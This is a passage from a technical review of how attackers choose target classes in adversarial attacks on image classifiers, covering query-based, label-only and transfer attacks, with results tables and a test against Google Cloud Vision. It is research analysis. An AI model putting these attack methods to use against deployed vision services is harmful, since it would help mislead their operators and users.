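Both attacks use random target lists. In one example, RisingAttacK makes a photograph of a redshank, a wading bird, produce a ranking that begins with "mask", "analog clock" and "slide rule". Such a list would look as suspicious as a set of labels that includes "car" but not "vehicle". The plausible rankings that motivate these attacks might be easier to produce, because similar classes tend to score highly together. They might instead be harder, because the attack has to separate the scores of classes that respond to the same changes in the image.

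## How can a target be chosen from the model's answers alone?

MALT, JMA and QuadAttacK all need the network's gradients. A black-box attacker has only the answers to queries, and each query takes time and may cost money. If the answers include the probability of every class, one query is enough to apply the runner-up rule. An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't tell which class is the runner-up.

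### Class drift

Many attacks with score access are random searches. SimBA takes one pattern at a time from a fixed set, adds it to or subtracts it from the image, and keeps the change if the probability of the true class falls. Square Attack does the same with random square patches when it uses the cross-entropy loss.

Lowering the true class's probability doesn't necessarily bring any other class closer to becoming the model's answer. With two classes, the answer changes as soon as the true class falls below 50%, but with 1,000 classes, the true class can still rank first at 0.2% if the others share the rest evenly.

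Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.60 and "wolf" 0.10, and 998 other classes share the remaining 0.30. One change to the image produces 0.57 for "dog" and 0.14 for "wolf". Another produces 0.55 and 0.09. SimBA would accept either change. The second lowers "dog" more, but it slightly raises the ratio of "dog" to "wolf", while the first cuts that ratio from 6 to about 4.

*Opportunistic Target Selection*, a 2026 paper by Florent Tariolle and Florian Yger, calls this problem class drift. The attack makes progress towards one wrong class, then another, and wastes the queries it used on classes it later abandons.

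Written in terms of logits, the true class's probability falls exactly when this quantity falls:

f_y − log Σ exp(f_k), summed over all k ≠ y.

The margin loss uses the largest wrong logit in place of the logarithm of the sum. With the sum, small rises in many wrong logits can count as much as a large rise in one. In the example, "wolf" has a quarter of the wrong classes' total probability, so a small rise in its logit counts a quarter as much as the same rise in every wrong logit.

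### Fixing the target after a few steps

Tariolle and Yger add a target to an untargeted attack while it is running:

1. Run the attack as usual for T steps.
2. Find the wrong class that now has the highest probability.
3. From then on, try to raise the probability of that class, and never change the target again.

The attack stops at any wrong answer, so the target only steers the search, as in MultiTargeted. The main experiments used a version that waits until the same wrong class has led for 8 to 15 steps in a row, depending on the attack, before targeting it. Switching to a target after a fixed number of steps, T, worked equally well in later tests, with no significant difference between any values of T from 5 to 500.

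The tests of the method used 100 ImageNet images, five standard models and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Square Attack, which used the cross-entropy loss, and SimBA ran for up to 10,000 iterations. Bandits, which uses its queries to estimate gradients, ran for up to 5,000. The table gives the success rate without a target, with the new method, and with an "oracle" target, the class that an untargeted run with the same random seed ended in.

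| Attack and target | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, no target | 77% | 85% | 84% | 43% | 46% |
| SimBA, new method | 78% | 90% | 85% | 70% | 52% |
| SimBA, oracle | 78% | 93% | 89% | 70% | 51% |
| Square Attack, no target | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Square Attack, new method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Square Attack, oracle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
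| Bandits, no target | 47% | 37% | 49% | 25% | 28% |
| Bandits, new method | 46% | 35% | 41% | 24% | 24% |
| Bandits, oracle | 47% | 33% | 43% | 25% | 25% |

The gains on ResNet-50 are large, and they persisted when Tariolle and Yger repeated the test with five random seeds. But this model accounts for two thirds of SimBA's total gain and all of Square Attack's. On the other four models, SimBA gained between one and six images out of 100, and any one of these gains could easily be due to chance.

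The new method's results are close to the oracle's, but the oracle's class may not be the best target. It is only the class that an attack subject to drift happened to reach, and another may well be closer, as Tariolle and Yger acknowledge. For SimBA and Square Attack, the new method chose the oracle's class in roughly 35% to 75% of runs, depending on the model, yet it succeeded almost as often as the oracle, so more than one class must have been good enough on many images.

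The choice of class still matters. With a random target on ResNet-50, SimBA succeeded 14% of the time and Square Attack 53%, well below their rates without a target.

### The runner-up does almost as well

The simplest alternative is to skip the untargeted steps and target the runner-up on the unmodified image. On ResNet-50, this succeeded 79% of the time with SimBA, compared with 80% for the full method, and 96% of the time with Square Attack, the same as the full method. (Tariolle and Yger don't state the iteration limit for this test, and SimBA's 80% matches neither the 70% in the table nor the 85% they report with 15,000 iterations.)

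SimBA gained nothing from waiting because its changes are so small that the leading wrong class stayed the same, and the method chose the original runner-up in every run. Square Attack's patches disturb the ranking more, and the class chosen after waiting matched the original runner-up 64% of the time. Taking five untargeted steps before the switch raised Square Attack's success from 96% to 99%, a difference of three images. Waiting adds almost no work, but most of the benefit comes from the older rule of targeting the original runner-up.

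Tariolle and Yger also compared the directions of the perturbations after 500 iterations of SimBA, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity to perturbations from a run aimed at the oracle's class was 0.17 for untargeted runs and 0.87 for the new method. Two SimBA runs that aim at the same class and try the same patterns will accept mostly the same changes, so the 0.87 is less impressive than it looks.

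### The margin loss already chooses a target

Square Attack normally uses the margin loss. To test their method, Tariolle and Yger replaced this loss with cross-entropy and ran both versions of the attack on ResNet-50 with 15,000 iterations.

| Loss | No target | Target fixed after a few steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 98.0% |
| Margin | 98.7% | 98.7% |

The margin loss already targets the highest-scoring wrong class at each step, and choosing that class once and keeping it as the target has nearly the same effect. The log-probability of the target t is f_t − log Σ exp(f_k), summed over all classes k. While the true class y holds most of the probability, this is close to f_t − f_y, the margin with its sign reversed. The two methods differ only if another wrong class becomes the highest-scoring one after the target is chosen.

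Gowal and colleagues found that a gradient attack can get stuck when it pushes toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest. That problem could hardly appear here, because the attack with the margin loss already succeeded on all but 1.3% of the images.

Tariolle and Yger argue that their method is still needed where the margin loss isn't available, because that loss requires logits and SimBA works with probabilities. But the attacker can compute the margin from probabilities:

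log P(y) − log P(k) = f_y − f_k.

The softmax denominator cancels out of the ratio between two classes' probabilities, so SimBA could accept a change whenever it lowers the ratio of the true class's probability to the highest probability among the wrong classes. Tariolle and Yger report no test of this version. Such a test would show whether a fixed target has any advantage for SimBA.

Giving Bandits a target lowered its success rate across all models from 37% to 34%. The oracle target didn't help either (35%), so a poor choice of class can't be the whole reason. Tariolle and Yger argue that estimating gradients already gives the attack a consistent direction. This is plausible but untested, and Bandits could in principle estimate the gradient of a loss that drifts.

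### No benefit on two defended models

Tariolle and Yger also attacked two adversarially trained ImageNet models, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, using 50 images. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of the images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%. There was no significant difference between attacking without a target, using the new method and using the oracle.

The paper attributes this to how difficulty is distributed across images. On the defended ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded in under 100 iterations or had still failed at the end for most images. Only 9 or 10 images were in the middle range, where a target had helped on the standard model, and the attack failed on nearly the same images with all three methods.

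The experiment doesn't establish that the survivors are infeasible, though Tariolle and Yger call them that. All three methods choose targets by following the same search, so they could all miss the same reachable class. MALT successfully attacked some images on defended models by targeting classes far down the logit ranking, which this method would be unlikely to choose. With only 50 images, the test could also have missed a gain of several percentage points.

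### With labels only, the starting image acts as the target point

An attacker who sees only labels gets no sign of progress until the label changes. Adding random noise will eventually produce some wrong label, but almost never the one the attacker chose from 1,000 classes. Targeted label-only attacks therefore usually start with a real image of the target class and move it towards the original image while keeping the target label.

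The outputs are hidden, so the attacker can't choose an output vector as JMA does. But the starting image determines which part of the target region the attack searches, and so where on the boundary it is likely to end.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues draws random changes that bring the image closer to the original and discards those that lose the target label. HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen and colleagues, learns from both outcomes. Each round has three steps:

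1. Use binary search between the current image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Apply many tiny random changes u_b at that point and record +1 if the label is the target and −1 if it isn't. The average of these signs times u_b estimates the direction that leads deeper into the target region.
3. Take a step in that direction and repeat.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions and with exact gradients, the L2 version converges to a stationary point, where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest point of the region is one such point, but there can be others. The earlier network, which labels a single number x as B when x is at least 1 or at most −1/3, has two for an original input of 0.1. An attack that starts from x = 2 ends at 1, which is 0.9 from the original, while one that starts from x = −2 ends at −1/3,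 which is about 0.43 away.

Chen and colleagues started each targeted attack from a random test image of the target class. On ImageNet, the median L2 perturbation after 1,000 queries was 9.75 without a target and 71.99 with one. After 20,000 queries the figures were 0.84 and 10.95, so the ratio grew from about 7 to 13. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the figures after 20,000 queries were only 0.13 and 0.21. Targeted attacks are inherently harder, but Chen and colleagues also blame the arbitrary starting image, which may trap the attack in a bad local minimum. They left the search for better starting images to future work.

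### The closest image is not the best start

*A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) gives some evidence against the seemingly natural choice of starting from the target-class image closest to the original. Its attack, qFool, draws a line from the original image to an image of the target class and finds where the line enters the target region. It then estimates the direction of the boundary there, moves slightly inward, and draws a new line from the original image through the new point.

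They attacked one photograph of a school bus with three target classes and three starting images for each, using about 100,000 queries per run. They label the distances as L2 in their table but call them mean squared errors in the text, which fits the size of the values better.

| Target class | Distance to the starting image | Final distance (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| French loaf | 0.159, 0.180, 0.182 | 5.27, 7.90, 5.79 |
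| Golden retriever | 0.122, 0.192, 0.211 | 3.09, 7.07, 3.08 |
| Sunflower | 0.126, 0.155, 0.200 | 7.06, 8.91, 3.60 |

For "sunflower", the farthest image gave the best result. For "golden retriever", the nearest and farthest did equally well, and the middle one did more than twice as badly. Over all nine runs, the correlation between the two distances is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few runs. Liu and colleagues explain that two images can have similar pixels without having similar features.

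The choice of image mattered at least as much as the choice of class. Within a class, the worst result was 1.5 to 2.5 times the best, while the averages for the three classes differed by a factor of 1.5. Some of this variation could be chance, since the attack is randomized and the table gives one run per image. Brendel and colleagues found two different minima just by repeating an untargeted attack on the same image.

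### How long a good start lasts

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested starting directions on a much larger scale in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*, though only for untargeted attacks. A ray-search attack looks for the perturbation direction θ with the smallest g(θ), the distance along θ from the original image to the first point the model misclassifies. Finding g(θ) takes a binary search with several queries.

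One version of the Prior-OPT attack starts from the best of 100 random directions. Another starts from the result of a PGD attack on a surrogate, a different model whose gradients the attacker can compute. The table gives the mean L2 perturbation over 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Attacked model | 1,000 queries: random start, PGD start | 10,000 queries: random start, PGD start |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 49.3, 22.9 | 4.03, 4.55 |
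| ViT | 26.6, 8.7 | 3.75, 3.51 |
| GC ViT | 39.5, 16.9 | 4.45, 3.96 |
| ResNet-101 | 18.4, 4.9 | 2.16, 2.11 |
| SENet-154 | 29.6, 12.0 | 3.39, 3.22 |

After 1,000 queries, the PGD start had made the perturbations 2 to 4 times smaller than the random start had. After 10,000 queries, they were only 2% to 11% smaller on four models, and on Inception-v4 the random start gave smaller perturbations. With Prior-Sign-OPT, a related attack that estimates gradients less accurately, the PGD start still made perturbations 17% smaller on Inception-v4 and 34% smaller on GC ViT after 10,000 queries. A good start therefore helps most when the attacker has few queries or a weak search method.

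The PGD start is available only for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, Ma and colleagues used the next class in the list as the target and gave every method the same image of that class. Using the same image makes the comparison fair, but it can't show whether a different image would have worked better.

Ma and colleagues' targeted attack also has to choose a target for the surrogate, because a direction that reaches the target class on the attacked model may reach a different class on the surrogate, or none. They use the class that the surrogate assigns slightly beyond the known boundary distance. If that is still the correct class, they search along the same direction for the first wrong one.

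### Finding a direction that works at all

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, study the starting direction for targeted attacks under an L∞ limit. They consider only directions that change every number in the image by the same amount, up or down. To turn an image of the target class into such a direction, they keep only the signs of its differences from the original image, so (0.4, −0.1) becomes (+1, −1). The resulting direction no longer leads to the target-class image and may miss the target region.

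They measured how often such directions reach the target class, using 5,000 original images per dataset and checking 200 distances along each direction. On CIFAR-10, directions from target-class images reached the target class 38.7% of the time, compared with 21.5% for directions from images of other classes. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 11.9% and 3.6%, and on ImageNet 10.1% and 0.5%. Directions from target-class images therefore succeed much more often, but on ImageNet about 90% of them still fail.

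Trying more directions helps only if they differ enough. On CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues generated sets of 200 directions by varying target-class images. Individual directions succeeded about as often in the least varied sets (38%) as in the most varied (40%), but only 73% of the least varied sets contained any direction that worked, compared with 98% of the most varied. If the 200 attempts had been independent, practically every set would have contained a working direction, but nearly identical directions tend to succeed or fail together.

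GuidedRay alters a target-class image by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and converts the result to a direction. It tests each direction with one query, at the altered image's distance from the original, and accepts the first that produces the target label. It then reverses the direction in blocks of pixel values and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer.

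The main test used 1,000 images per dataset, each with a random target. Every attack except RayS received the same single image of the target class. The L∞ limit was 0.03 for the CIFAR datasets and 0.2 (51/255) for ImageNet. The ImageNet limit is far above the usual 4/255, so these perturbations would often be visible. Within 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, 30.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 40.2% of ImageNet images. The best rival on each dataset reached 69.5%, 26.1% and 35.5%, respectively.

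RayS, which uses the same block reversals, never succeeded on ImageNet. It starts by brightening every pixel equally, regardless of the target, and Ma and colleagues describe it as an untargeted method. Its failure shows that a targeted attack needs information about the target class, but RayS is a weak baseline.

More images of the target class improved GuidedRay's results considerably. The next table gives its success rate after 5,000 queries.

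| Target-class images available | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 42.8% | 71.4% |
| 30 | not tested | not tested | 77.4% |
| 50 | not tested | 49.1% | not tested |

On ImageNet, nearly all of the difficulty was in finding a first direction. With one target-class image and up to 10,000 queries, the search found a direction in only 42.0% of trials. With ten images, it found one in 75.1%. The final success rates were only slightly lower, at 40.2% and 71.4%, so most attacks that found a direction went on to succeed. The generous limit of 0.2 must have made it easier to succeed after finding a direction.

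GuidedRay stops at the first direction that works, so extra images help mainly by letting it find a start more often, not by letting it choose the best one. An attacker using HopSkipJump could also use extra images, by finding where the lines to 30 different images cross the boundary and starting from the closest crossing. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this and gave only GuidedRay the extra images, so its advantage with many images is unclear.

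One of the reported measurements conflicts with the others. The one-query test accepted 47.2% of directions from ImageNet target-class images. A direction passes this test only if it reaches the target class, yet only 10.1% reached it in the earlier experiment. The 47.2% may be a share of only the directions that work, or the test may have allowed pixel values outside the valid range, whereas the earlier experiment clipped them.

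A better start helped untargeted attacks much less, since almost any starting direction leads to some wrong class. On ImageNet, GuidedRay's untargeted version had a 93.9% success rate within 5,000 queries, compared with 93.4% for RayS. Defended models were a much greater obstacle to targeted attacks. On two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries, and none of the other attacks tested exceeded 1.3%. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often GuidedRay found a starting direction on these networks, so it's unclear whether more images of the target class would help there too.

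## How does the target affect attacks carried over to another model?

An attacker who can't send thousands of queries to the victim (the model under attack) can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and then submit the image to the victim. If the victim makes the intended mistake, the attack has transferred. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) defines the targeted transfer probability as the chance that a black-box model, drawn at random from those the attacker might face, ranks the target class first. Most experiments instead test one fixed victim and report the share of images that it assigns to the target class.

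Papers don't always measure targeted transfer in the same way. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) distinguishes the success rate over all images from the "targeted transfer rate", which covers only the images that reached the target on the surrogate. If 60% of images reach the target on the surrogate, and half of those also reach it on the victim, the transfer rate is 50% but the success rate is 30%, assuming no image reaches the target on the victim alone.

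### Why a chosen class transfers less often

An untargeted attack transfers if the second model also misclassifies the image, whereas a targeted attack transfers only if that model assigns the image to the target class.

Suppose that both models take two numbers as input and answer A at (0, 0). Their logits are

surrogate: A = 1, B = 2·x₁ + x₂, C = x₁
victim: A = 1, B = x₁ + 2·x₂, C = 3·x₁.

The attacker's target is B. On the surrogate, the shortest perturbation that ties B with A is (0.4, 0.2), and extending it by 10%, to (0.44, 0.22), changes the output to B. On the victim, the extended perturbation gives B a logit of 0.88 and C a logit of 1.32, so the output is C. The perturbation therefore transfers as an untargeted attack but not as a targeted one.

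Going further in the same direction doesn't help, because the victim's logit for C stays above its logit for B at any distance. Yet with the perturbation (0.34, 0.36), which is less than 1% longer than (0.44, 0.22), both models classify the input as B. The attacker misses it because the surrogate's logits give no reason to choose it.

In published results, targeted attacks transfer to another model less often than untargeted ones. In an experiment on CIFAR-100 reported in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), 56% of targeted attacks transferred, compared with over 80% of untargeted ones. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) estimated how often attacks on each image transfer. For targeted attacks, the mean rate was 2%, and no image had a rate above 60%.

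*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that one team's untargeted attack fooled most undefended networks about 90% of the time or more, but its targeted attack transferred poorly. The team tried randomly altering the image during the targeted attack, a common way to keep a perturbation from fitting one model too closely. The classifiers then usually gave a wrong label other than the target.

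Part of the difficulty of targeted transfer may have come from stopping attacks too early. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that targeted attacks need many more steps than untargeted ones. When they carried attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 using a loss that raises the target's logit, the success rate was 29.3% after 20 steps, 63.3% after 100 and 72.5% after 300. With cross-entropy, it was 26.9% after 20 steps and 42.6% after 300. They also found that random resizing and padding was the most helpful of three standard techniques for targeted transfer.

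Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gradient. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, where p_t is the target's probability, so it shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds on the surrogate. The derivative of their loss is always −1. But their attack divides each gradient by its size and then takes a step of fixed length, which should cancel this effect except for rounding errors.

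The direction of the step also differs. Cross-entropy moves the image along

Σ p_j (∇f_t − ∇f_j), summed over all j ≠ t,

so it works hardest against the classes that compete with the target on the surrogate. The logit loss moves along ∇f_t alone. If the victim has other competitors, as in the example above, effort spent on the surrogate's competitors may be wasted. Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

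### Features that both models recognise

When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, the results began to look like the target class. They conclude that targeted transfer depends on meaningful features that different models learn, whereas an untargeted attack can exploit patterns that people wouldn't recognise. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* describes transferable examples as lying where the two models' distributions for the target class overlap. An image with strong visual evidence of the target is likely to lie there, but adding that evidence can destroy the original content. In the extreme case, the attacker has drawn a dog, and the victim model is essentially correct when it labels the image "dog".

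Models also look for a class in different parts of the image. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, show an attack with the target "marmoset" for which the surrogate's evidence lay in one area of the picture while three other networks looked elsewhere. All three transfers failed. Their remedy is to produce evidence for the target in many places:

1. Divide the image into 16 blocks and pick 9 at random.
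2. Make a copy of the image for each chosen block, with everything outside the block replaced by a uniform colour.
3. Take one gradient step that makes the target more likely on the full image and all nine copies, then repeat with newly chosen blocks.

When the surrogate was VGG-16, its area of attention went from covering 25–38% of the victim's to covering 50–64%, depending on the victim. The average success rate of a cross-entropy attack rose from 0.2% to 10.2%. Most attacks still failed, so the mismatch between the models' areas of attention can't be the only obstacle.

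Using a surrogate trained on slightly perturbed images can also help. For the plain logit attack, replacing an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained this way raised the average success rate over the same four victims from 38.6% to 46.0%. The gain was largest on Inception-v3 (9.1% to 26.1%), while success on VGG-16 fell from 61.9% to 55.9%.

### From the runner-up to the least-likely class

Zhao and colleagues also varied the target's rank in the prediction for the unmodified image. The next table gives the share of attacks that transferred. "Po+Trip" is an older loss designed for targeted transfer.

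| Target's rank | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd (runner-up) | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th (least likely) | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Success falls steadily with the target's rank for all three losses, but it falls by 65 points for cross-entropy and only 31 for the logit loss. The choice of target therefore changes which attack looks best. An experimenter who tested only the runner-up would prefer cross-entropy, which is the worst of the three for targets ranked 10th or lower.

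Rank is an uneven measure of how far apart the classes' logits are. If the 1,000 logits have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, classes in the middle of the ranking have similar logits, and those at the ends are further apart. This would explain why the logit attack loses 12 points between the 800th and 1,000th ranks but only 6 between the 500th and 800th.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) repeated the test with attacks carried over from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 and got nearly the same results for the logit loss, from 83.7% for the runner-up to 52.4% for the least-likely class. It also found two ways of rescaling the logits that outperformed the logit loss. A third, based on the margin, did much worse than those two for targets below the 200th rank.

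### What assigned targets do

*Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) found that choosing targets at random made transfer results fluctuate considerably, and it describes choosing them by rank as the alternative.

Most work on targeted transfer solves the problem by using a dataset from a NeurIPS 2017 competition. It contains 1,000 images similar to ImageNet photographs, each with a true label and an assigned target label. Even if different groups test two attacks years apart, they use the same pairs of image and target, so neither attack can do better because it was given easier pairs. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a recent benchmark, still uses this dataset, with 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones.

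The dataset's assigned targets are about as hard as a class in the middle of the ranking. For attacks carried over from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, Zhao and colleagues report success rates on the assigned targets of 42.6% with cross-entropy, 54.7% with Po+Trip and 72.5% with the logit loss. When the target is the 500th-ranked class, the rates are 43.1%, 53.6% and 71.0%. Results on the dataset therefore describe an average case and don't show how quickly an attack weakens as its target becomes less likely.

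Even with fixed targets, other parts of the test setup can make attacks hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues point out that many papers combine several surrogates, some with nearly the same architecture as the victim. In that setting, all three losses reached average success rates of 84% to 88% after 100 steps, so the test was of little use for comparing them.

### A test with twenty surrogates

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) compared easy, assigned and hard targets in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, using an attack that starts as a pure transfer attack and then uses a few queries. The attack computes a perturbation against 20 surrogates at once, weighting them equally in the loss, and submits the perturbed image to the victim. If that fails, it raises and lowers the weight of one surrogate, computes a new image for each setting, and keeps the one with the lower loss on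 the victim. It then adjusts the next surrogate's weight in the same way.

They ran the test on 100 images from the NeurIPS dataset, with DenseNet-121 as the victim.

| Target | Average confidence before the attack | Success rate | Average queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.08 | 100% | 1.02 | 2 |
| Assigned in the dataset | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 100% | 1.64 | 13 |
| Least-likely class | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 97% | 2.20 | 15 |

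Attacks on the runner-up class took an average of 1.02 queries and a maximum of 2, so the first image worked for 98 of the 100 targets, without any feedback. The average for the least-likely class must leave out the three failures, since no counted attack took more than 15 queries. If each failure used the full budget of 50, the average over all 100 images would be about 3.6.

The success rates differ by only three images, which could be chance. The number of queries rises with difficulty, as the results of Zhao and colleagues would suggest, but the target has little effect here because the surrogates include DenseNet-161 and DenseNet-201, close relatives of the victim, and because the attack can correct a failed transfer. In the main experiment, with all 1,000 images and their assigned targets, the first query succeeded 75.5% of the time and the full search 99.4%. A few rounds of feedback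 can thus make up for most of the drop in success caused by an average target, if the attacker has a varied set of surrogates and sees the victim's scores.

### Random and hardest targets in recent work

Zeng and colleagues report results separately for random targets and for the least-likely class. The table gives success rates, averaged over four victim models, for the plain logit attack and for their strongest combination, which adds the everywhere scheme to CFM, an attack that mixes in features from other images.

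| Surrogate | Logit: random, least likely | CFM with everywhere: random, least likely |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.6%, 25.8% | 69.8%, 59.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2%, 12.3% | 61.4%, 51.6% |
| VGG-16 | 7.7%, 3.9% | 26.1%, 17.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.1%, 3.0% | 26.8%, 30.2% |

For the first three surrogates, the strongest attack's success rate falls by 9 to 11 points when the target changes from a random class to the least likely one. The choice of surrogate has a larger effect. Attacks made with ResNet-50 reach the least likely class more than twice as often as attacks made with VGG-16 reach a random one.

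Inception-v3 is an exception. When it was the surrogate, the average success rate was higher for the least-likely targets, supposedly the hardest, than for random ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. Most of the differences are small, and Zeng and colleagues offer no explanation. The same few classes may rank as least likely for many images, in which case the result would depend on how easy those classes are to reach. It would help to know how many different classes the least-likely targets include.

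With ResNet-50 and the logit loss, the everywhere scheme added 11.1 points for random targets and 10.3 for the least-likely class. Zeng and colleagues call the improvement "even more remarkable" for the hardest targets, but this is true only in relative terms.

### Which examples should represent the target?

Some attacks aim at real examples of the target class instead of its label, so the attacker has to choose the examples as well as the class. LOTS moves the output towards the average of several such examples. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes the activation attack as moving the image's internal features towards those of one carefully selected photograph.

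Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Any Target Can be Offense* for GAKer, a network that generates the perturbation in a single pass from an original image and a target image. During training, GAKer learns to make the attacked image's features in a surrogate model point in the same direction as the target image's features. A second term in the loss does the same for the features of the perturbation alone.

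Sun and colleagues trained GAKer on 200 ImageNet classes. For each class they kept the 325 images with the lowest classification loss, meaning those a classifier recognises most confidently. Images of blurred or partly hidden objects tend to have a high loss, and training on them lowered the success rate. Using more than 325 images per class also lowered it slightly, probably because the additional images were less clear. For attacks on the training classes, they used the lowest-loss image of the target class. For the other 800 classes, they picked the target image at random from ten low-loss images.

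The next table gives success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SU is an ordinary iterative attack that needs no training for any class. Its figures are for the 200 training classes.

| Victim | GAKer, training classes | GAKer, unseen classes | SU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 83.4% | 23.1% | 83.2% |
| VGG-19 | 82.2% | 26.0% | 75.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.0% | 23.8% | 81.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 34.3% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
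| ViT | 20.8% | 1.4% | 8.2% |
| DeiT | 50.3% | 5.0% | 21.8% |
| CLIP | 20.1% | 4.4% | 6.9% |

(The paper's text gives 41.69% for unseen classes on VGG-19, but its table shows that this is the result on the surrogate itself.)

Sun and colleagues stress the contrast with HGN, an earlier generator that reached at most 0.15% on unseen classes, roughly the rate of guessing among 1,000 classes. This is expected, because HGN receives only the target's label and has never learned what an unseen label means. SU is a more demanding comparison, because its success rates are higher than GAKer's unseen rates on all seven victims. It should do about as well on the other 800 classes, since it trains on none of them. GAKer's advantage is speed, because it needs one pass where SU takes 300 steps.

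GAKer did better than SU when Sun and colleagues asked two vision-language models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA, whether the image contained the target. For unseen classes, Qwen-VL's answer was yes for 52.6% of GAKer's images and 35.4% of SU's, and LLaVA's was yes for 56.5% and 42.7%. Getting a yes to a question that names the target is easier than getting a classifier to rank the target first among 1,000 classes, and the answer was also yes for 7–8% of unmodified images.

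A good example doesn't make every class reachable. Success rates varied widely among the 800 unseen classes, and some were almost impossible to produce.

### When the models have different labels

GAKer needs no target label, so in principle it could target a class that the surrogate wasn't trained on. The experiment above doesn't test this. The 800 classes were new to the generator, but the surrogate was a standard ImageNet network trained on all 1,000 classes, so its features already distinguished them.

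*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* (2021) studies models with no labels in common. The attacker picks a proxy, a class on the surrogate that resembles the desired class on the victim. For example, the attacker targets "lizard" on the surrogate to make the victim label an image "snake", or "insect" to make the victim label it "beetle". An attacker who can query the victim a few times could test a proxy by submitting ordinary photographs of lizards and checking how often the victim labels them "snake".

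The class of the original image also affects success, but its effect varies by pair. Monkey photographs, for example, were good starting points for some pairs but not for others. Only an attacker who can choose the original image can exploit this.

The label set of a commercial service is largely unknown to the attacker. Zhao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels, with 100 images computed on four surrogates. They counted an attack as successful if the target, or a label with a similar meaning, appeared anywhere in the list. The logit attack succeeded for 18% of images, while the true label disappeared from the list for 51%. With a single surrogate, Zeng and colleagues got success rates of 6% for the logit attack and 47% for CFM with the everywhere scheme. Both groups had to judge which labels were similar enough to count, which may explain part of any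 difference between their figures.
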